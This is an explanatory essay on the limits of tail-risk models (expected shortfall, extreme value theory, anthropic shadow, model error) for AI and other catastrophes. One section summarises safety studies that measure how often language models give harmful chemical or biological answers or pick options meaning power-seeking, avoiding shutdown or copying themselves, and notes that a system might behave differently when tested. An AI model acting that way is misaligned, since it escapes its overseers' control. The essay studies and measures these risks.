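# The limits of tail-risk models in planning for AI and other catastrophes

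## What tail-risk models are and what planners ask of them

A tail-risk model is a method for estimating how likely rare and very harmful events are, and how much harm they would do. The name comes from the shape of a probability distribution, in which ordinary outcomes cluster in the middle and extreme ones lie in the tail. Insurers, banks and flood engineers have long used such models to set premiums, reserves and the height of levees. Economists and AI researchers now apply the same thinking to unprecedented disasters, including ones that advanced AI might cause.

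Planners who take the possibility of an AI-caused catastrophe seriously have to decide how much a government should spend now to prevent one, and how much a company or an insurer should set aside to pay for one. No such catastrophe has happened, so they cannot work out these amounts from past losses.

On the spending side, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US agencies put on an average American life when they set safety policy, about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). But money may do little to lower the risk. Jones therefore multiplies three quantities: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption.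 With figures that he regards as lower bounds, and with *s* for the share of GDP that goes to prevention, the result is

*s* / (1 − *s*) ≥ 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

or a little under 2% of GDP.

The middle number, the 1% risk, is the only one that can't be looked up. In Jones's fuller model, where extra money buys less and less safety, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP if the extinction risk is 1%, and 8.3% if it is 0.5%. With his other baseline values unchanged, it falls to zero when the risk is below roughly 0.25%. In a large survey that Jones cites, AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risk is near 1%, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates. However, they assume that the payment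 would remove the risk entirely, which nothing available today can do. They also estimate that actual spending on AI safety research is close to zero percent of world consumption.

How much money to hold back for losses is no more settled. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, while the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*, OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, estimates that an AI catastrophe would cause about $100 billion of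 direct damage and trillions in wider economic fallout. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. There is no record of comparable losses, so it is hard to show that either side is wrong.

### The basic measures

Suppose a city has worked out the chances of different yearly losses from one kind of industrial accident. The figures are invented and few enough to check by hand.

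| Loss in the year | Chance of this loss | Chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| $10 million | 6% | 4% |
| $50 million | 3% | 1% |
| $200 million | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| $2 billion | 0.2% | 0% |

The right-hand column gives the exceedance probability, which is the probability that a loss is larger than a stated size. For $50 million it is 0.8% + 0.2% = 1%. The return period is one divided by the yearly exceedance probability, so a loss above $50 million has a return period of 100 years and a loss above $200 million one of 500 years. (Hydrologists, who use both terms for floods, also count events that exactly equal the stated size.)

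Return periods mislead people. A "100-year flood" can happen two years in a row because, as USGS's *100 year flood* explains, the chance is 1% every year. Over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one such flood is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% threshold was chosen because it seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation, according to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. A model can estimate the probability of a given flood, but someone has to decide which probability is tolerable.

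Banks approach the table from the other direction: they fix a probability and look up the loss. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability. At 1%, the city's VaR is $50 million. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond that point:

(0.8% × $200 million + 0.2% × $2 billion) ÷ 1% = $560 million

The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rules on how much capital banks must hold, gives both definitions. For market risk, those rules have shifted from VaR to expected shortfall. The table shows one reason to prefer expected shortfall. If the worst loss were $20 billion instead of $2 billion, expected shortfall would rise to $4.16 billion, but VaR would stay at $50 million because it depends only on where the worst 1% begins.

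Averaging over the whole table, zeros included, gives the expected loss of $7.7 million a year. Planners often tie budgets to this figure. A well-known result in information security holds that, under broad assumptions, the best level of protective spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to the control of AI agents. The city's ceiling would be about $2.8 million a year. If the worst loss were $20 billion, the ceiling would be about $16 million, entirely because of one row of the table, which describes a loss the city would expect once in 500 years.

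The city's losses have a fat tail, meaning that a few extreme events can account for most of the total harm. The $2 billion row contributes $4 million of the $7.7 million expected loss. If the two largest losses were $60 million and $70 million instead, VaR would still be $50 million, but expected shortfall would drop to $62 million and the once-in-500-years row would contribute only about 5% of the expected loss. The losses would then have a roughly thin tail, where extremes are only somewhat worse than ordinary bad years and the worst year on record is a fair guide to the worst year to come. The record is a poorer guide when the tail is fat, because the next record loss may be far larger than the last.

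### Chance, ignorance and events outside the record

Even if the city's table is exactly right, next year's loss could be zero or $2 billion, and research cannot remove this chance variation. The table may also be wrong, because the 0.2% in the last row rests on very few observations. More data reduces this lack of knowledge, which risk analysts call "epistemic uncertainty." Hydrologists want at least ten years of measurements before they estimate return periods, and USGS notes that they have more confidence with thirty.

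*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the uncertainty about AI risk to lack of knowledge. There is little history to draw on, and outside researchers often have no access to a system's internal parameters. Developers also lack a full account of how their systems work, because they fit billions of parameters to data rather than assemble parts whose functions they chose.

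The same probability can describe two different kinds of risk. Suppose a technology is said to carry a 1% chance of catastrophe in the coming decade. This could mean that every decade carries an independent 1% chance, in which case the risk grows to almost 10% over a century. It could also mean that analysts put 99% on the technology being harmless and 1% on its being certain to cause a catastrophe within ten years. The risk over a century is then still 1%, because a decade without catastrophe would show that the technology is harmless. A planner should want lasting protection in the first case, but in the second it may be best to fund early research into whether the technology is lethal.

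The fresh-draw reading treats probability as a frequency that repeated trials would reveal, while the other treats it as a degree of belief that new evidence should change. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) review how researchers estimate existential hazards and observe that degrees of belief dominate that field. But Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, reports that risk scholars tend to regard some uncertainty as too extreme to quantify usefully. "Deep uncertainty" is the usual term for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities.

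A further distinction is between rare events of a known kind and out-of-sample shocks. A flood higher than any on a river's record is rare, but the smaller floods on that river still carry information about it. If someone then builds a dam upstream, the record no longer describes the river. An out-of-sample shock is an event of a kind or size absent from the data or assumptions on which a model was built. For the city, a $20 billion accident would be one, because the table stops at $2 billion. An event that is out of sample for one model may be routine in another.

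AI losses can be unlike any in an insurer's records, in kind as well as in size. Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as a break-in to a server. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that an AI agent can cause a loss while using access its owner deliberately gave it. A long history of break-ins may therefore be little help in estimating such losses. Many losses may also occur at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports the view of Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not an error by one AI provider that set off thousands of claims at once. An insurer that prices each customer's accidents as independent events excludes that case by assumption.

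Bank regulators have a partial solution for risks with little data. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a risk factor with too few real price observations is "non-modellable", and a bank must leave it out of its expected-shortfall model and treat it separately. The rule applies only to factors that someone has already identified, so it doesn't help with a shock that nobody has thought of.

### What changes when the harm is existential

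An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ordinary risk modelling depends on repeated trials, which existential risks don't allow. An insurer with a poor model of house fires will find out within a few years and correct it. Carl Sagan, whom Beard and colleagues quote, remarked that apocalyptic predictions cannot be checked by experiment, "at least not more than once". Smaller disasters and near misses may still provide evidence, but only through a disputable argument about how they relate to an existential catastrophe.

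A reserve against a 500-year loss makes sense because the insurer collects premiums in the other 499 years and still exists afterwards to settle the claims. An existential catastrophe would allow no such recovery. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses a traditional list of conditions for insurance, including random losses, probabilities and severities that an insurer can assess, and a bounded maximum loss. Extinction fails the last condition outright, and current knowledge of AI makes it doubtful that insurers could assess the probability. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all presuppose harm that someone can pay for afterwards, so only prevention is left. That seems right for existential catastrophes, whatever one thinks of the piece's proposal to delay share sales, but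 reserves would still matter a great deal for an AI disaster costing $100 billion.

Expected shortfall is also difficult to calculate here, because it requires a figure for the loss in the last row. Jones counts only people now alive in his main calculation. Including future generations raises the loss by an amount that depends on how much one values them, which can't be determined from data.

### Where the estimates come from

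Analysts can fit a curve to past events and use it to estimate the chance of a larger one. This suits hazards with a long record, such as asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and solar storms. Where the event has no precedent, they can build a causal model of how the harm would arise and estimate the probability of each step. If a disaster needs a dangerous capability to exist (10%), someone to misuse it (20%) and the safeguards to fail (5%), its probability is 10% × 20% × 5% = 0.1%, provided each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. The third method is expert judgement, which ranges from one scientist's offhand number to panels that work under fixed rules.

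In practice the three overlap, because experts usually supply the figures for a causal model when data run out. Estimates of AI risk have relied heavily on opinion. Of the 66 sources in the review by Beard and colleagues, first published in 2020, 45% relied at least partly on someone's subjective view without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument, including every source that dealt with AI. Researchers have since begun to build causal models of AI risks, though Touzet and colleagues still found in 2025 that published attempts at estimation mostly measured what AI systems can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate.

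A scenario is an internally consistent account of how events could unfold, with or without a probability. Engineers often treat it as the first stage of a risk model, in which they describe the path from hazard to harm before attaching numbers. Touzet and colleagues argue that both stages are necessary because scenarios without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. Some futurists instead compare several futures and ask what each decision would lead to. Beard and colleagues reply that someone must still divide limited money and attention among threats, which requires numbers. This argument is persuasive for a finance ministry choosing between pandemic and AI budgets, but less so for an emergency planner who only wants to know whether a city could cope with a month without its power grid.

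Estimates of tail risk go wrong in four main ways. There may be too little data to estimate the chance of the worst outcomes. The model's theory, structure or calculations may be wrong, which is called model error. People and systems may respond to a risk measure once something depends on it, so that it no longer tracks the risk (an instance of Goodhart's law). And the people who produce and use the numbers judge small probabilities badly.

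## Extrapolating from observed events to larger ones

Analysts can sometimes estimate the size of rare events from limited data. Engineers with forty years of river levels regularly estimate the height of a flood they expect once in a thousand years. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the far tails of very different distributions take similar shapes. An analyst can therefore describe a tail with two or three numbers and extend it past the largest event on record.

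### How to fit a tail

Statisticians first applied the theory to block maxima, such as the highest river level in each year. Since the 1970s they have increasingly used every observation above a high threshold, an approach called "peaks over threshold". *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) recounts the history of this approach.

The analyst first chooses a threshold. If it is very high, only a handful of observations remain. If it is low, ordinary events dominate the fit, although their pattern may be a poor guide to the extremes. *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) describes these as two conflicting dangers. Even a close fit to the available data does not guarantee a good extrapolation beyond them, according to *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis*.

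Next comes the curve. Above a high enough threshold *u*, the excess *y* approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > *u* + *y*, given X > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The analyst estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from the observations above the threshold. If ξ is negative, events have a maximum possible size. If ξ is zero, the chance of a larger event falls exponentially with size, so the tail is thin. If ξ is positive, the chance falls only as a power of size, so the tail is fat.

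The probability of exceeding any higher level then follows by multiplication. Suppose a river passes the threshold twice a year on average, and the fitted curve gives each such flood a 1 in 2,000 chance of topping the levee. Multiplying the two gives an overflow about once in 1,000 years, even if no recorded flood has come near the top of the levee.

Extrapolating from recorded events assumes that future events come from the same process. *Understanding Parameter Saliency via Extreme Value Theory* (2023), a paper on neural networks, states the standard form of this assumption, which is that the observations are independent and share one distribution. A new dam upstream breaks this assumption for river floods, and adding decades of data from before the dam then makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

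### How much twenty extreme events can tell

Suppose a country has recorded 20 industrial accidents costing more than $100 million in the past century. (The figures are again invented.) The simplest fat-tailed curve is the Pareto distribution, under which the chance that such an accident costs more than *x* million dollars is

P(X > *x*) = (100/*x*)^α

The exponent α corresponds to 1/ξ in the earlier formula, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. At an exponent of 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely, but at an exponent of 1 it is only ten times less likely.

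If losses follow a power law with tail exponent α above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1) times the minimum, or 3 times the minimum at an exponent of 1.5 and 11 times at 1.1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite because larger losses don't become rare fast enough to keep it finite. Real losses can't exceed the value of everything people own, so the true average is finite, but at these exponents the average of past losses is a very poor estimate of it.

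Analysts often estimate the exponent with a formula developed by the statistician Bruce Hill. They divide each loss by the threshold, average the natural logarithms of the results, and divide one by that average. Suppose the 20 accidents give an estimate of 1.3. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of observations, here 1.3/√20 = 0.29, so the 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.9.

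| Exponent | Average loss per accident | Return period of a loss above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Infinite | About 125 years |
| 1.1 | $1.1 billion | About 800 years |
| 1.3 | About $430 million | About 2,000 years |
| 1.5 | $300 million | 5,000 years |
| 1.9 | About $210 million | About 32,000 years |

Based on the same century of data, a $10 billion accident could be about as likely as not within a long lifetime, or rarer than once in all of recorded history. Halving the width of the interval would take about 80 accidents, or another three centuries of data. A budget tied to expected loss, like the city's 37% ceiling, would nearly quadruple if the exponent were 1.1 instead of 1.5, and the data can't show which value is right. The interval is also calculated by assuming a Pareto curve, so it leaves out any error in the theory behind the fit.

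### The dispute over forecasting fat-tailed events

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians disagreed publicly about what policy makers should do with such wide uncertainty. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued that nobody should forecast a fat-tailed quantity with a single number, mainly because a sample average converges very slowly when the tail is fat. At a tail exponent of about 1.13, where 20% of cases make up 80% of the total, an average needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 from a bell curve. As a rule of thumb, they regard anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. Cirillo and Taleb had earlier used data from 72 historical pandemics to estimate an exponent below 1 for pandemic deaths.

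Contagion helps explain such a low figure. Each case causes further cases, so an outbreak's size grows exponentially with its growth rate, and a small error in the rate produces a very large error in the estimated deaths. Taleb and colleagues illustrate this by simulating a million growth rates from a thin-tailed distribution. The resulting outbreak sizes have a tail exponent of only 0.5, and a single draw dominates the sample.

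They still see a use for data. Estimates of the tail exponent stabilise with far fewer observations than estimates of the average, and the Netherlands designs its dykes around a fitted tail of extreme sea levels. For contagious risks that threaten a whole society, they favour early precautions over waiting for a better forecast. They also warn that the past intervals between pandemics understate the present risk, because modern travel lets an outbreak spread much further.

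Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed that the forecasts had been poor. Models of swine flu, for example, had predicted between 3,100 and 65,000 deaths in the UK, where 457 people died. But they objected to the 72 pandemics as a heavily selected sample of the most famous outbreaks. The first in the sample to originate in sub-Saharan Africa is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920, and thousands of other outbreaks with more than 1,000 deaths may have left no trace. If most of the missing ones were small, the true tail is thinner than estimated, because omitting small events makes Hill's average too high.

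In reply, Taleb and colleagues point out that extreme value theory deliberately focuses on the extremes, and that nine random selections of 30 pandemics from the 72 all gave similar exponents. This shows that random gaps in the record would have little effect on the estimate, but it doesn't answer the objection that the gaps are systematic. A better test of that objection would be to raise the threshold until it includes only pandemics too large for chroniclers to have missed. *COVID-19: Tail risk and predictive regressions* also reports pronounced heavy tails in several countries' daily infections and deaths, but daily counts within one pandemic are a different quantity from total deaths across many.

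Ioannidis and colleagues add that competent modellers already forecast whole distributions, so Taleb's criticism of single-number forecasts doesn't apply to them. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agreed with Taleb about single-number forecasts but called forecasts of distributions "really hard". He also noted that Ioannidis had predicted fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, which was far too low, so forecasts had erred in both directions.

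Fitting a model to the tail of a distribution also doesn't determine how extreme an event planners should prepare for. Ioannidis and his co-authors ask whether a government should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance, and how much it should sacrifice to do so. They also want planners to consider the extreme harms of precautions equally, such as the 1.4 million extra tuberculosis deaths that prolonged lockdowns might cause by 2025. This is reasonable, because comparing the worst case of a disease with the average case of a lockdown biases the decision toward a lockdown.

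The argument then spread to forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the most accurate probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors had dismissed the work on superforecasters as a "masquerade". Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments asked about events with a likelihood of 10% to 90% and were not designed to measure tails. They accept that the benefit of such methods may shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But they argue that precaution needs probabilities too, because without some judgement of how likely a worst case is, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology.

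Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered with a formula. For losses above a threshold *K*, the contribution to the expected loss is

*K* × P(X > *K*) + ∫ P(X > *x*) d*x*, integrated from *K* to infinity

A forecaster who multiplies the probability that a loss exceeds *K* by *K* counts every larger loss as if it were exactly *K* and omits the excess. For a Pareto tail with exponent α, the omitted part of the expected loss is 1/(α − 1) times the included part, so it is twice as large at an exponent of 1.5 and ten times as large at 1.1. At 1.1, a forecaster using this method could do well in tournaments that ask whether losses will exceed $100 million and still underestimate the expected loss from such events by a factor of eleven.

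They also show that a limited error in a probability can produce an unlimited error in the corresponding loss. This result depends on how uncertain the forecaster is. If the forecaster considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the expected loss is infinite whenever the exponent is 1 or less. If the forecaster gives much less weight to probabilities near zero, the same formula gives a finite expected loss at lower exponents too.

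A better probability estimate helps with some decisions but not others. Taleb and colleagues doubt that anyone would act differently if the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea rose from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. The formula matters most for harms that vary in size, such as deaths in a pandemic or claims on an insurer. The size of human extinction is fixed, at least if one counts only people now alive, so a planner mostly needs to know its probability.

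Probabilities extrapolated to larger events are hard to check. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 passage by Taleb and Tetlock, who wrote that nobody had worked out how to run a forecasting tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that such a tournament might have to last for millennia.

### What a quiet record proves

If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest yearly probability compatible with *n* event-free years at 95% confidence. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

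No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Eighty years without nuclear use give an upper limit of about 3.7% on the annual risk, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of nuclear use in the next decade would be 31%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without nuclear use. The true risk could be far below the limit, because a record with no events gives no lower limit above zero.

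Another approach is to treat every yearly rate as equally plausible at first, then update on the record. After *t* years without an event, the chance of *s* more is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 80 years without nuclear use, this gives a risk of 1 in 81, or about 1.2%, for the next year, and an even chance of another 80 years without use. With no events on record, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption about the rate.

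The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this reasoning to safety-critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for *t* hours without failing and the assessor has no other evidence, the chance that it will survive another *t* hours is about one half. Civil aviation standards commonly allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years, and the test conditions would have to match real use. If the program changed, testers would have to start again unless they could show that the change was harmless. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing cannot establish such reliability, and they doubted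 that other evidence, such as good development practice, was strong enough to make up the difference.

### Records that only survivors can keep

A large enough nuclear war might have left nobody alive to study the historical record. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the record therefore understates the risk of such events. If a catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 Earth-like planets, and observers survive on one in ten of those 50, then 55 planets still have someone to study the past. Only five of the 55, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their history, although the true rate was 50%. If nobody could survive it, no surviving civilisation would find such a catastrophe in its past, however high the risk.

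The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose only one nuclear war in ten would have left anyone to keep records, and an analyst therefore compares only histories with survivors. The upper limit on the annual probability of nuclear war, based on 80 years without one, then rises from 3.7% to about 28%. If no such war were survivable, those 80 years would set no upper limit.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that analysts should not correct for the fact that survivors can only observe a record without extinctions. Survival is itself evidence, because it would be surprising if the risk were high. Two theories might seem equally credible beforehand, one with an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and the other with 10%. The chance of surviving 80 years is 92% under the first and 0.02% under the second. If survival counts as evidence, it favours the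 first theory by more than 4,000 to 1. If analysts take survival for granted, a record without extinctions is certain under both theories, so the odds stay even.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Critics of the anthropic shadow often use an example from the philosopher John Leslie, in which fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be foolish to say that his survival needs no explanation. Defenders can answer that in a large universe some civilisation was bound to survive by luck, and that its members would reason just as we do. The critics seem to have the better case about the risk to one particular planet, because we know that we survived, which was less likely than some civilisation surviving somewhere.

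Even if survival counts as evidence, as the critics hold, it is weak evidence about new risks. Humans have existed for around 200,000 years, which puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 67,000 a year. That limit applies to asteroids and volcanoes, which were a threat throughout that time, but not to nuclear weapons or advanced AI, which are too recent. Four years of powerful AI without a catastrophe would show only that the risk is below about 53% a year.

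### Forecasting rare AI behaviours from small tests

AI developers have an advantage over historians of nuclear war, because they can run a test thousands of times and measure how close each run came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to apply extreme value theory to AI. (The lead author is Erik Jones of the AI company Anthropic, not the economist Jones.)

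Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users then send it billions a day. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no failures in 1,000 queries is compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or 3 million failures per billion queries.

When a model passes a test of 1,000 queries, the result doesn't show how likely it was to fail each one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Measuring this for each query gives a tester 1,000 probabilities, the largest of which form the tail of a distribution.

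Because the probabilities may be tiny, the method converts each one into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). It then assumes that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three limiting forms that extreme value theory allows for maxima. In such a tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries above the score) = *a* × score + *b*

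The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶) and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and extending the straight line shrinks it by another third for each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst in a billion about 45%.

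To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects and measured how likely four Claude models were to give a fixed harmful answer. They made forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a second experiment, they used 100,000 different sets of background instructions to tell a model what kind of assistant to be, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

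The baseline was a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all queries, both ordinary and extreme. The table shows the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| What the researchers forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the harmful-information queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
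| Share of those queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of background instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better throughout, and in the second row the log-normal method became worse as the test set grew. More data on ordinary queries reduced the uncertainty in its estimate of the tail, but the estimate was still wrong. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate falsely reassures a developer. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time.

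An average error of 1.7 still means the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. The researchers also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involve very small probabilities, since the average error in absolute terms was below 0.02. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query in the test set can change its slope considerably.

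Looking only at the worst query can miss the risk from many queries combined. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation, so most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed answer as a stand-in. This misses some of the risk, because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a way to measure the total risk with less computation. To show that the risk exists, they first sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, 10,000 times each, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000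 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 18%.

To avoid so many attempts, they use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from this altered version, and weight each one by

probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

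If the altered version gives some harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The weighted average estimates the original model's risk, and it matched the results of plain repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

However, 10,000 attempts without a harmful answer only show that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000, so plain repetition can't confirm the much smaller estimates that importance sampling also produces. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is noisy at very low probabilities. The method also requires access to a model's internals and relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful.

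### When deployment stops resembling the test

Angell and colleagues also had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A developer who tested only the original wording would have had no reason to worry about that request.

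They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and did so accurately. But because they divided the requests at random, different wordings of the same request could end up in both groups, so the requests in the second group closely resembled those in the first. The second group was also little more than twice the size of the first. This was an easier test than that of Jones and colleagues, who predicted risks for sets of queries up to a thousand times larger than their test sets. Neither team has tested predictions across a factor of a million, which is the jump from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries from users.

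Both forecasts depend on the same condition as the engineer's flood estimate. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and say they did not study the effects of a shift in that distribution. They suggest building tests from past usage or small trial releases and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. This should work for stable, everyday use, but it is less promising against attackers, who change their approach when one fails, or when new abilities lead people to use a model in new ways. It also would not help with a system that behaves differently when tested. The experiments covered single responses, whereas many AI systems now carry out long tasks in which one action changes the situation for the next.

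Even a small change in use can matter at this scale. If one query in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the test set, a service with a billion queries a day receives a million of them daily, and the fitted line contains no information about them.

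## Allowing for the chance that the model is wrong

A developer might fit a line to results from 1,000 test queries and extend it to estimate a probability for a billion real ones. The estimate holds only if the line stays straight and users behave like testers. Most estimates of rare catastrophes depend on similar assumptions, and few include the chance that one of them is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to include it.

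Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument behind an estimate. A scientific report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The planner needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose scientists estimate the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader allows only a one in a thousand chance that it has a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, and the scientists' own figure adds only one in a billion. The reader's estimate is therefore about a thousand times higher than the published one. If the disaster did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. A claim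 that a disaster is impossible needs the same correction, because the chance is zero only if the argument is sound.

Allowing for a possible flaw in the model matters mainly when the estimated risk is very low. An allowance that raises a 0.001% estimate to 0.002% would raise a 10% estimate only to about 10.001%. The stakes must also be high, because an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire doesn't deserve the attention that the same extra chance of a billion deaths does.

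### How often arguments fail

Retractions give a rough lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. One analysis of biomedical papers, which Ord and colleagues cite, found that journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. However, physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

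For a more detailed estimate, Ord and colleagues split an argument into its theory (T), its model (M) and its calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers take a theory of gravity, build a model of the bodies involved and their positions, and calculate the paths. The theory and the model need only be accurate enough for the purpose. The formula treats calculation mistakes as independent of errors in the theory or the model, since people can get the arithmetic wrong whatever theory they use.

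Simple mistakes are common even where lives depend on the answer. Hospital studies suggest that staff give the wrong dose in 1% to 2% of drug administrations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. All these rates date from 2008 or earlier, and none comes from estimates of catastrophes.

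The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a failed model. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory. He calculated how long the planet would have taken to cool, but nobody yet knew that radioactivity was heating it from within, so checking his arithmetic would not have exposed the problem.

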